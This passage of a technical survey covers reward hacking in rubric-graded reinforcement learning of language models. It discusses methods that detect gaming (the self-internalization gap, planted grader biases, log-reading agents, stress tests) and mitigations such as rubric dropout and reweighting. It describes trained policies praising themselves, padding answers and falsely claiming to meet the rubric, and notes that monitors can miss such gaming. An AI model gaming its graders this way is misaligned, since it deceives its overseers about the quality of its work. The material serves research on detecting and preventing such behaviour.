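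A measure kept out of training can still become less accurate. The LessWrong post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes preliminary experiments in which training a model against a language-model monitor sometimes degraded a deception probe, which looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, even though the probe wasn't used in training. Training against the probe also degraded the monitor in some cases. This is another reason to have experts label samples of the policy's answers repeatedly during training.

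### Separating gaming from noise

Comparing average scores can hide gaming on a few prompts. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, instead compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints, using small models about the size of GPT-2. The training reward came from a learned reward model, and a Claude model judged how helpful each answer was. In the most aggressive training setting, the scores changed as follows:

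| Training reward | Judge's score | Abahana's label | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |

In the other 136 of the 256 cases, at least one score didn't change. Abahana reports a reward hacking rate of 14.45% (37 of 256). But if the two scores had moved up and down at random, each row would have about 30 cases, and the actual counts are well within the range expected by chance. The classification counted changes as small as 0.00000001, so much of this "reward hacking" could be noise.

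The same problem affects the study's main methodological finding, that checkpoint averages hid reward hacking in 3 of 12 settings. Looking at individual prompts is sensible, but the training reward will always rise and the judge's score fall on some of them by chance. To find out how many, a developer can sample two sets of answers from the same checkpoint and compare them as if they came from different checkpoints. Only a count above that number is evidence of gaming.

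Abahana also trained a model to predict reward hacking from measurements taken before each change. It caught 79% of the cases, but only about one alarm in six was correct. Some of its success may come from regression to the mean. An answer that gets a high score from the judge partly by luck will probably get a lower one next time, whether or not the policy is gaming anything.

A second reference grader can help detect changes in the graders' errors. If the two graders' scores move in opposite directions by more than noise would explain, at least one grader's error has changed, and the developer needs people to find out which.

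### The self-internalization gap

Each panel check needs three strong models to grade every test answer. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that takes less compute because it uses only the policy and the rubrics. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The developer then measures how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric.

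They used 300 test prompts and sampled ten answers to each, with the rubric in the system prompt, where developers place general instructions. For every answer $o_{ij}$, they calculated the average log-probability per token with the rubric in the prompt, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$, and without it, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$. The gap at checkpoint $t$ is the average difference over $N$ prompts and $K$ answers per prompt:

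$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes these answers more likely. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.60 with the rubric and −0.95 without it. The gap is −0.35, so removing the rubric makes each token about 70% as likely, on average. If the gap later shrinks to −0.10, each token is about 90% as likely without the rubric, which means the policy's default behavior has moved closer to its behavior with the rubric.

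In the four main runs, the correlation between this gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both curves rise early in training and then level off, and any two curves with that shape would correlate strongly. The timing of the peak is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. With a strong grader, the training score, the panel score and the gap all peaked near the end, so only the runs with a weak grader show whether the gap is better than the training score at identifying when the panel score peaks.

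Mahmoud and colleagues also tested larger policies on the medical prompts with the weak grader. The gap and the panel score peaked at the same checkpoint for the models with 7 billion parameters (step 250) and 14 billion parameters (step 200). For the model with 32 billion parameters, the gap peaked at step 325, while the panel score was highest at step 400, the last checkpoint. They report that stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while stopping at the training score's peak would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Both losses are small, but the panel grades against the rubric, so its score doesn't reflect any harm that the rubric leaves out.

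The gap probably works because calculating it doesn't involve a grader. A policy that can read the criterion about taking a temperature will usually explain how to do it. But if a weak grader accepts "keep an eye on the temperature", training can teach the policy to write that instead. The policy then becomes less likely to write a real explanation without the rubric, so the gap stops shrinking or starts to grow. The policy already has most of the ability it needs. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the rubric was in the prompt, about twice the trained policy's best score without the rubric.

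The gap can shrink for the wrong reasons. For example, the policy might learn to ignore the rubric in its prompt, which would make its answers equally likely with and without the rubric and reduce the gap to zero. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for a related problem, declining quality in the answers written with the rubric, by having the panel grade those answers at ten checkpoints in each weak-grader run. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, so the answers hadn't become worse. Other developers would need to repeat this check on their own runs.

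Answer length doesn't explain the difference between the runs. The gap is an average over tokens, so longer answers full of predictable phrases could also shrink it. But answers grew more with the weak grader (4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times in science) than with the strong one (2.8 and 1.6 times), and the gap stopped shrinking in the run with the weak grader.

Self-praise would be harder to catch. The same network writes the answers with and without the rubric, so a policy that learns to praise itself may do so in both. If the answers still met every criterion, neither the gap nor the panel's scores would reveal the change. The weak grader's errors in these runs mostly involved missing content, which the gap is well suited to detect.

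The gap also can't show what is missing from the rubric. With the strong graders, it kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model. The gap tracks $R^*$, the score a perfect grader would give under the rubric, not intended quality.

Developers shouldn't add the gap to the reward, because the policy could then raise its reward by ignoring the rubric in its prompt. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related training method that avoids this problem by using a separate, larger model as a teacher. The teacher sees the rubric, and the smaller model learns to match the teacher's word choices without seeing it. The smaller model can't change what the teacher would write, so it has to change its own answers.

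### Planting a bias to find when gaming starts

To test a method that detects the start of gaming, researchers need to know when gaming started. Wang and colleagues made this possible by planting biases in the grader of their training environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), which they presented in June 2026. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B gives the ordinary rubric score, called the clean score, and a second copy decides only whether the answer earns the bonus of 0.5. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learns from the combined reward, while the researchers record the two parts separately. The clean score is an imperfect measure of quality because it also comes from a language model. When two of the researchers graded answers from 24 sampled training steps, their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average.

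In two of the eight runs, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus. These were the runs that rewarded blessings in instruction-following tasks and the fixed format in health answers. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare for the policy to discover during the run. If so, a longer run might still have led to gaming.

They defined the start of gaming as the first step at which two measures both passed their thresholds. One is the reward gap, the average difference between the combined reward and the clean score. The other is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature, according to fixed text-matching rules. They smoothed both measures over five steps and tried twelve combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share. They took the most common result as the start of gaming and used the earliest and latest results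 as a range.

The two measures are less independent than they look. The clean score cancels out of the reward gap, leaving 0.5 times the share of all answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn it. An answer counts as high-scoring if its combined reward is at least 0.99, so an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49. The onset therefore marks when the trick becomes common, even if the clean score is still rising.

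The table lists the six runs in which gaming occurred. The odds ratio in the last column compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. For example, if 30% of successful answers and 20% of unsuccessful ones had the feature, the ratio would be (0.3/0.7)/(0.2/0.8), or about 1.7.

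| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

One table in the paper lists step 460 for the run that rewarded certain words in health answers, but the paper's detailed results consistently give step 91 for that run and step 460 for the self-praise run.

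Within each task, gaming started earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues explain that a feature that often appears in good answers gets reinforced along with them. If the order within each task were random, this pattern would appear in both tasks only once in 36 times. But self-praise came last in both tasks, so the two orders aren't really independent, and something else about self-praise could explain the delay. The ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is overall, which probably matters too. A feature in 10% of early answers gives training far more to reinforce than one in 0.1%.

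In the health run that rewarded certain words, a smaller bonus delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. Gaming started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0.

Once gaming starts, it can spread quickly. In the same run with a bonus of 0.5, the share of answers with the feature passed 20% at step 93 and 60% at step 111. Checks every 25 steps, the interval Mahmoud's group used, could have missed the whole rise. The fixed format spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whatever the size of the bonus. When asked for this format, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A policy may therefore exploit a difficult trick more slowly, even when the reward is large.

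### Searching the training log for a spreading trick

Wang and colleagues used these runs to test a detector. The detector is a language-model agent that reads saved answers from different training steps, along with the prompts, the rubrics and the combined score. They didn't give it the clean score or tell it which feature earned the bonus. The agent can choose which steps to read, count phrases, write short programs and keep track of its hypotheses.

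The best version of the agent used Qwen3.5-plus. It found gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of when the gaming began were off by a total of 120 steps. The run with the fixed format accounted for 82 of these, because the agent gave step 383 instead of 301, which is still within the range of 301 to 443. In the other five runs, it was off by between 4 and 16 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had a total error of 198 steps with the same model, so the specialised procedure seems to help.

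They also tested a simpler monitor, which judged three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing steps. Although it had access to the policy's chain of thought, it missed gaming in three of the six runs, all three on health questions. When it was also shown the training score, it missed the same three runs, and its total error on the others rose from 217 to 300 steps.

The health runs show why a monitor needs to compare answers from early and late in training. In one run, the policy learned to end its answers by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more questions. That is a normal thing to write to a worried parent, so a monitor that reads one such answer has no reason to flag it. The warning sign is that this ending was occasional early in training and later appeared in most high-scoring answers.

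Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can reveal a trick but not when it began. An early version of the agent, using a weaker model, made only this comparison in the run that rewarded certain words on instruction-following tasks. It found the gaming but placed the onset at step 631, the final checkpoint, instead of step 116. The successful agents sampled widely across the run, identified a suspicious pattern, measured how common it was at several steps, and then looked more closely at the steps where it increased. Wang and colleagues recommend the same procedure to human auditors.

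These results don't show how often the agent would raise false alarms, because the researchers evaluated it on the six runs with gaming, not on the two without it. A policy's style also changes during healthy training, and an agent told to look for gaming might report every change as gaming. The agent also worked from completed logs, so it could identify a trick in late answers and then trace it back through earlier ones. During training, it would have only the answers so far, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure how long it would take to detect the gaming from those.

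The agent can also estimate the onset well and still misdiagnose the problem. Another version of it dated the start of self-praise in the health run to within one step but described the problem as a format template. A developer who acted on that report might change the wrong criterion. Because the agent costs only about $0.05 per run, the developer can run it several times and check whether the explanations agree.

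### Stress-testing the grader on current answers

A common pattern in the answers doesn't prove that the policy is gaming the grader, because better answers may also share a format. A stress test can help show whether it is, by changing an answer in a way that should have a known effect on its score. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses this approach to detect gaming. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper covers DPO (a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) and systems other than language models, but not rubric-scored training.

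In rubric-scored training, a developer can remove a suspicious feature from an answer $y$, leave everything else unchanged to get $y'$, and have the training grader score both. The average difference shows how much of the score depends on the feature:

$$S_t = \mathrm{mean}\left[R(y) - R(y')\right]$$

Suppose the average score at step 100 is 0.62, or 0.60 when the closing paragraph is removed from each response. At step 400, it is 0.81, or 0.63 without the closing paragraph. The score has risen by 0.19 with the paragraph but only 0.03 without it. If the paragraph contains no useful information, most of the apparent progress came from gaming. If it lists the warning signs that call for a doctor, the grader is right to reward it. Somebody has to read the removed paragraphs to find out which is true.

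*RubricRobustness* tests graders by damaging answers they have already scored. It reverses the meaning of statements, deletes parts of the answer, or adds irrelevant text. Reversing or deleting relevant statements should lower the score, and irrelevant text shouldn't raise it. A developer can repeat these tests on the policy's answers at each checkpoint. If reversing statements lowers the score less as training continues, the grader may be giving credit for mentioning a topic without checking the claim.

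Another option is to change the grader's instructions and leave the answers alone. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this after noticing gaming in policies trained on RubricHub's science questions. Before reinforcement learning, one policy had learned from finished answers that a larger model wrote with the rubric in view. The other had learned by matching the larger model's word choices, as described above. At step 600, simple phrase matching flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers for mentioning the rubric or claiming to be correct, compared with 1.7% of the second's.

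The researchers then had the same grader, Qwen3-32B, rescore the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone. The first policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. If the unflagged answers kept their scores, the first policy's flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57 points. One of them, which had received full marks, described a physics derivation without carrying it out, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." On the same question, the second policy worked through equations and scored 0.648.

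Phrase matching takes almost no computation, but it finds only phrases that someone has thought to look for. Regrading takes more computation and catches only the kind of empty claim that the new instructions describe. In this case, the grader could detect the problem once the researchers described it in the prompt. A stricter prompt wouldn't help with a medical error that the grader lacked the knowledge to detect.

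### Length, repeated templates and entropy

Developers can track a few other signs in the training log without calling another grader. The simplest is answer length. Answers in Mahmoud's medical runs grew longer with both graders, but the weak grader led to a larger increase and to more gaming. Length alone can't identify gaming, because some added text can improve an answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that some of the extra text in their longer science answers was intermediate steps, stated assumptions and unit checks.

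Repeated templates are a more specific sign. A developer can count the most common opening and closing phrases and compare them with those from the first few training steps. For each phrase that has become more common, the developer can also check whether answers containing it score above their rollout group's average. If they do, GRPO is reinforcing the phrase, either because it raises the score or because it tends to appear in better answers. The developer can find out which by removing the phrase and regrading the answers.

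A policy that keeps returning to the same template also becomes more predictable, which lowers its entropy. At each position in the answer, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that the policy could write next. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 99%, it is about 0.06. Wang, Shi and colleagues found lower entropy in policies trained on finished answers than in those trained by matching word choices, even when both had similar rubric scores. But they measured entropy on health questions and documented the gaming on science questions, so their results don't show that one predicts the other. Entropy can also fall because a policy has learned to avoid bad answers. A sudden drop is a reason to read the answers, not a reason to stop training.

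A developer can calculate length, phrase counts and entropy at every step, and use a reference panel or the self-internalization gap every 25 to 50 steps. Judges that are not shown the rubric should compare the current policy with the untrained one several times during a run, because the other automated checks mostly depend on the rubric being sound. When the signals disagree, experts should examine the answers that caused the disagreement before the developer changes the grader or the rubric.

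| Signal | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training score | Nothing extra | Stalled learning | Gaming of any kind |
| Reference panel with the rubric | Several strong models and a fixed set of test prompts | Credit that the training grader gives wrongly, including the exploitation rate | Omissions from the rubric and errors that all the graders share |
| Judges without the rubric | Strong models and answers from the untrained policy | Padding, irrelevance and errors that the rubric doesn't cover | Errors the judges don't recognise or styles they happen to like |
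| Self-internalization gap | The policy's token probabilities, the rubrics and several new answers per prompt | The point at which the policy stops moving towards the answers it writes when it sees the rubric | Omissions from the rubric and tricks the policy uses with or without it |
| Agent that reads the log | Saved answers from many steps | Visible habits that spread during training | Subtle false claims; its false alarm rate is unknown |
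| Stress test | A suspected feature, edited answers and regrading | Points that depend on that feature | Tricks nobody suspects |
| Phrase counts | Saved answers | Known tricks and repeated templates | The same trick in different words |
| Length and entropy | The training log | Sudden changes in style | Gaming that leaves style unchanged; both also change in healthy runs |

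## Varying which criteria count at each step

The mildest intervention for a developer who finds gaming is to keep every criterion as written and change which ones earn reward at each training step. Rubric Dropout (Yang and colleagues, August 2026) chooses those criteria at random. POW3R, from *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), instead gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's current answers differ.

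### The decline without dropout

Yang's group first trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics without dropout, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to separate test prompts. The medical test used 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench, and the science test used 368 questions from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions with rubrics. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so the group used it only for these checks.

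On the medical prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On the science prompts, Claude's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in that run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Some of the drop may be due to answers being cut off.

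By then the policy was earning about 98% of the available points on its medical training prompts. The answers in a rollout group could therefore differ on only a few criteria, and GRPO scales such small differences up to the same size as large ones. This may have helped prolong the decline.

### One random subset per rollout group

Rubric Dropout removes a random share $f$ of the criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. Let $m_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ stays and 0 if it drops out. The list of these values is the mask, and the score becomes

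$$\tilde R_i = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_{k,i}}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $s_{k,i}$ is the grade of answer $i$ on criterion $k$. The grader still marks the whole rubric in one call, so dropout adds no grading cost, and all evaluation uses the full rubric.

All the answers in a rollout group share one mask, because with separate masks training could favour one of two identical answers. The repaired fever rubric gives 5 points for warning signs, 3 for fluids, 2 for temperature advice and 5 for avoiding a wrong dose. Suppose the policy writes the same answer twice, and it lacks only the temperature advice. If the mask for the first copy drops the temperature criterion and the mask for the second drops the dose criterion, the first copy scores 13/13 and the second 8/10.

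Sharing the mask also makes the denominator irrelevant. Let $c_i = \sum_k m_k w_k s_{k,i}$ be the points that answer $i$ earns on the remaining criteria, and let $Z$ be any positive divisor that depends only on the mask. Unless all the answers tie, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{c_i/Z - \mathrm{mean}_j(c_j/Z)}{\mathrm{std}_j(c_j/Z)} = \frac{c_i - \mathrm{mean}_j(c_j)}{\mathrm{std}_j(c_j)}$$

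because $Z$ divides the top and the bottom alike. A developer therefore has no normaliser to tune.

To see what the mask does to learning, write $\delta_{k,i}$ for the difference between an answer's grade on a criterion and the group's average grade. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the masked advantage is $u_i(m) = \sum_k m_k w_k \delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, its mean and variance are

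$$E[u_i(m)] = (1-f)\,u_i(\mathbf 1) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i(m)] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $u_i(\mathbf 1)$ is the value under the full rubric. Suppose one answer beats its group on a single criterion worth 8 points, and another beats it on eight criteria worth 1 point each. If half the group meets each of these criteria, both answers have an advantage of 4 under the full rubric and an average of 2 with 50% dropout. But the first answer's advantage is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

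Noise slows learning, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the noise from dropout holds back tricks aimed at one criterion more than it holds back broad improvement. They offer this as motivation and don't claim to have established the mechanism. But the noise affects a real improvement on a single criterion just as much. Every criterion also drops out equally often, so a tidy summary that satisfies "well-organized" still earns the same share of the average reward.

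GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also depends on the mask. With four criteria and a minimum of three, only one can drop out of the fever rubric at each step. In a quarter of the steps, that would be the dose criterion, and answer B, which gives temperature advice and a wrong dose, would beat A by 2 points. In a group containing just those two answers, the division would give B an advantage of +1, as large as A's in the other three quarters of the steps. Yang's group mention setting the dropout rate to zero for criteria that must always count, but they didn't test it. This would be a sensible precaution for a criterion about dangerous doses.

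### A slower decline from a similar peak

The table gives Claude's scores, in percent, for runs without dropout and with about 30% or 50% of the criteria dropped. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Model size | Peak: none / 30% / 50% | Late average: none / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 31.2 / 30.9 / 31.5 | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 |
| Medical | 4B | 27.9 / 28.0 / 28.8 | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 |
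| Medical | 1.7B | 19.8 / 20.1 / 19.8 | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 67.5 / 69.4 / 69.8 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 / 62.6 / 63.4 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 / 53.6 / 52.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout changed peak scores by less than a point in medicine and by at most 3.3 points in science. Its main effect was on the late average, which it raised by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Scores still declined with dropout. By step 600, the 8B science runs had fallen 16 to 18 points from their peaks, compared with 21.5 points without it.

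Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout. The 8B science run without dropout scored 67.5% at its peak, ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't afford a strong reference grader to locate the peak, or who wants some protection if training runs past it.

The medical gains are also less certain than the table suggests. Yang's group repeated a dropout setting only once, when they trained the 4B medical model twice with 50% dropout. The late average was 26.2% in one run, which is the figure in the table, and 23.1% in the other, slightly below the run without dropout. The 3.1-point gap between these two runs is as large as the biggest medical gain. The science results are better evidence because dropout improved the late average in all six comparisons, though each result comes from a single run.

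At step 600, GPT-4o-mini gave the 8B policies trained with and without dropout credit for nearly the same share of criteria, but Claude confirmed more of that credit when training had used dropout. With 50% dropout, the share of science criteria that Claude accepted rose from 46.0% to 53.4%. The improvement was largest on criteria that require analysis. Claude's acceptance rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9% on criteria that require a comparison, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% on criteria that require examples.

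Yang and colleagues tried five dropout rates on the 8B medical model. The late averages were 28.2% without dropout, 28.7% at a rate of 20%, 29.2% at 30%, 28.5% at 40%, 30.1% at 50% and 27.7% at 60%. The team recommends 30–50% and suggests that at 60% the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that matters. Noise alone can't explain the lower average at 60%, because $f(1-f)$ is 0.24 there and 0.25 at 50%. But the differences between rates are small compared with the gap between the two repeated 4B runs, so the sweep is better evidence for a broad range than for any particular rate.

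Six hundred steps cover only about 1.3 passes through the data, so dropout might only delay the collapse. To check this, Yang's group extended the 8B runs with no dropout and with 50% dropout to two full passes. The dropout run continued to score higher and receive less unearned credit in both domains. The group also compared the runs at points where GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited the same share of criteria. After the first pass, Claude scored the dropout run 0.2 to 2.5 points higher in medicine and an average of 1.6 points higher in science. This suggests that dropout did more than slow the same changes in the policy, although each condition had only one run.

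Dropout had a larger effect on peak scores in an outside test. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and tested it on four chat, science and medical benchmarks. Dropout raised the peaks by 1.6 to 3.5 points and the late averages by 1.3 to 4.2 points. In the chat run without dropout, scores on criteria about conciseness fell while the total rubric score rose. They attribute this to those criteria's small share of the total weight. Their own method groups criteria into broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style, standardises the scores for each quality within the rollout group, and averages them equally. It beat the better dropout rate by 2.9 points in the late chat average but was about level with dropout in medicine, where the rubrics were already more balanced.

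Dropping criteria discards information, which can lower a model's scores. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the 8B model's full-rubric score on its medical training prompts fell only from 98.0% to 97.6% with 50% dropout. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, trained a different 4B model with GPT-5.5 as the grader. When GPT-5.5 marked only a random half of the criteria, the model's average score on their four test sets fell by 2.3 points. With a strong grader, there may be less gaming for dropout to prevent, so the lost information may matter more.

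### Duplicated criteria and Block Dropout

Dropping a criterion has little effect if another one rewards the same thing. One RubricHub question is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion rewards noting that the injury is less common after age 5 and very rare after 7. Another rewards explaining the decline after 5, and a third requires a separate section stating both facts.

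If $r$ criteria are effectively copies and each drops out independently with probability $f$, all $r$ drop out with probability $f^r$. At a 50% rate, that probability is 0.25 for two copies and 0.125 for three. Rubric Dropout removes a fixed number of criteria, so the probability is slightly lower. If 15 of 30 criteria drop out, two given copies both drop out with probability of about 0.24. Dropping the copies as a group raises the probability to 0.5, however many there are.

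Block Dropout groups similar criteria before training. An embedding model converts each criterion into a vector, and a program links criteria whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. The program groups linked criteria into blocks, but splits very large blocks back into single criteria. At each training step, the method drops whole blocks until it has removed about half the rubric's weight.

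Similar wording is only a rough guide to similar meaning. In the elbow rubric, one block combines the usual age range, which is the answer to the question, with a rule requiring two names for the condition to appear at least twice each. Dropping the block removes the most important fact along with a pointless rule.

On a small sample of science answers, Yang's group found that independently dropping half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria carried much of the same information. They estimate that dropping blocks would remove about 30%. Late in training, Block Dropout averaged 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than ordinary dropout in science and 0.8 to 2.8 points higher in medicine. The 2.8-point gain came from the later of two pairs of 4B medical runs. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout was 1.1 points worse.

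### Giving more weight to criteria that separate answers

Tyagi and colleagues designed POW3R to speed up learning, not to prevent gaming. They observe that a criterion's weight reflects how much it matters in a finished answer, while its value for training depends on whether the model's current answers differ on it. In samples from two untrained policies, roughly half of all criteria, including important ones, gave no signal because either every answer in the group met them or none did.

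POW3R multiplies each weight by a factor based on the pass rate $p_j$, the share of the group's answers that meet criterion $j$:

$$g_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)+\epsilon} \qquad\qquad \alpha_j = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\right)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the weighted average of $g$ over criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The clip function keeps the factor between 0.67 and 1.5. Suppose a category has three equally weighted criteria, and of 16 answers, 8 meet the first, 1 meets the second and all 16 meet the third. The factors are then about 1.50, 0.98 and 0.67. POW3R then rescales the weights so that each category keeps its original share of the score. It also smooths the factors between passes through the data.

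*RuACT* (2026) points out that the policy still learns nothing from the third criterion, whatever its weight. In practice, the first criterion in this category now counts about one and a half times as much as the second.

Tyagi's group tested POW3R on HealthBench and on their own set of questions about images, averaging three runs per setting. POW3R gave the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons and needed 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps to reach a given validation score. On HealthBench's hard questions, Qwen3-4B scored 32.7% with POW3R, compared with 29.6% with ordinary weights and 28.0% before training. The training and test graders were both small GPT-5.4 models, so the tests could miss any bias the two share.

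In Yang and colleagues' medical test, POW3R did worse than no intervention. Its late average was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary run, which scored higher at every checkpoint they compared. POW3R's peak of 31.0% was about the same as the ordinary run's, so it fell behind only afterwards. The training grader also gave POW3R more unearned credit. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R puts more weight on the criteria the policy is learning to game. For instance, when half the answers in a group use a trick, the pass rate on the criterion it satisfies may be close to 50%, which is where POW3R gives the most weight.

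Yang's group ran POW3R only once, at its default settings, and with a slightly changed method. They left out the balancing between categories, because RubricHub has no category labels, and also the smoothing. Tyagi co-authored both papers, so an unsympathetic test is less likely, but that doesn't make up for the changes.

Other tests of reweighting were more favourable. Yazdani and colleagues found that POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by an average of about 0.9 points across four test sets. In *RuACT*, a similar method raised the average score slightly at both model sizes, although on HealthBench it helped only the larger model. Those runs lasted 200 steps, whereas the decline in Yang's medical run began around step 240. Reweighting may speed up early learning but make long runs worse, though only one run supports the claim about long runs.

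### Faults that every subset shares

*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that Rubric Dropout acts during training and leaves the rubric's own defects in place. Random subsets of a rubric's criteria can't supply a missing criterion, such as the one about aspirin that the fever rubric lacks.

Dropout and POW3R still add up the points, so an answer can make up for missing something essential by meeting several easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this problem with Qwen3-4B on medical questions. When the model was trained on an ordinary weighted sum, its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Changing the weights did not prevent the fall. The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and awarded a group's points only if an answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method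 also cancels a group's points for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with it scored 36.8, still well below its score before training.

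## Revising the rubric while training runs

To add a missing criterion, such as the one about aspirin, developers can revise the rubric by hand between training stages or have a model revise it at every step. The policy's answers are a good guide to what is missing.

### How a fixed rubric goes stale

A rubric reflects the answers its writers expected. As training changes the policy, the policy starts to make mistakes that the rubric doesn't list. Criteria that once separated good answers from bad ones also stop doing so, because every answer now gets credit for them. In the science run where Wang, Shi and colleagues found a policy claiming to satisfy its rubric, all eight answers in the group got full marks on 41.2% of prompts by step 600, so the rubric score gave no training signal on those prompts. The answers still had plenty of room to improve, because many of the high scores were undeserved.

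In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 9,000 real user requests, each with a fixed checklist. The model's win rate against GPT-4.1's answers peaked around step 100 and then fell. When every checklist also included two general criteria against gaming, the decline began at about step 220.

They also show how a fixed error builds up. In an idealised update with step size $\eta$, the relative probability of a good answer $y^+$ and a bad one $y^-$ after $T$ steps is

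$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y^+)}{\pi_T(y^-)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^-)} + \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[R_t(y^+)-R_t(y^-)\big]$$

where $R_t$ is the rubric score at step $t$. Suppose the good answer starts out 20 times as likely, but the rubric scores the bad one 0.2 higher, and $\eta$ is 0.5. After 30 steps the two are equally likely. If the developer repairs the rubric at step 20, so that the good answer scores 0.1 higher from then on, it takes another 40 steps to get back to 20 to 1. Real GRPO updates are less regular, but a late repair still has to undo what the policy has already learned.

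### Revision by hand between stages

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in stages, first on instruction-following and then on creative and emotional tasks. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers looked through answers with unusually high rewards and sorted the tricks into patterns. Their published defence covers two of these patterns, opening with praise for the user's question and praising the answer itself. Rezaei's group cites this paper for self-praise.

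The defence is a separate set of grading instructions for all later stages. The grader first checks whether the opening sentence compliments the question. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the field. The grader then looks for statements, notes or bold text that praise the response itself. An answer with either fault scores zero, whatever its other merits.

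Huang and colleagues call this a deterministic filter, but the published version is a prompt for a language model, so it can make mistakes, and an answer it wrongly flags loses its whole reward. Even when applied correctly, the rule can penalize an honest answer. If a student asks whether a research question is good, an honest answer that opens with "Yes, this is a good question" would score zero.

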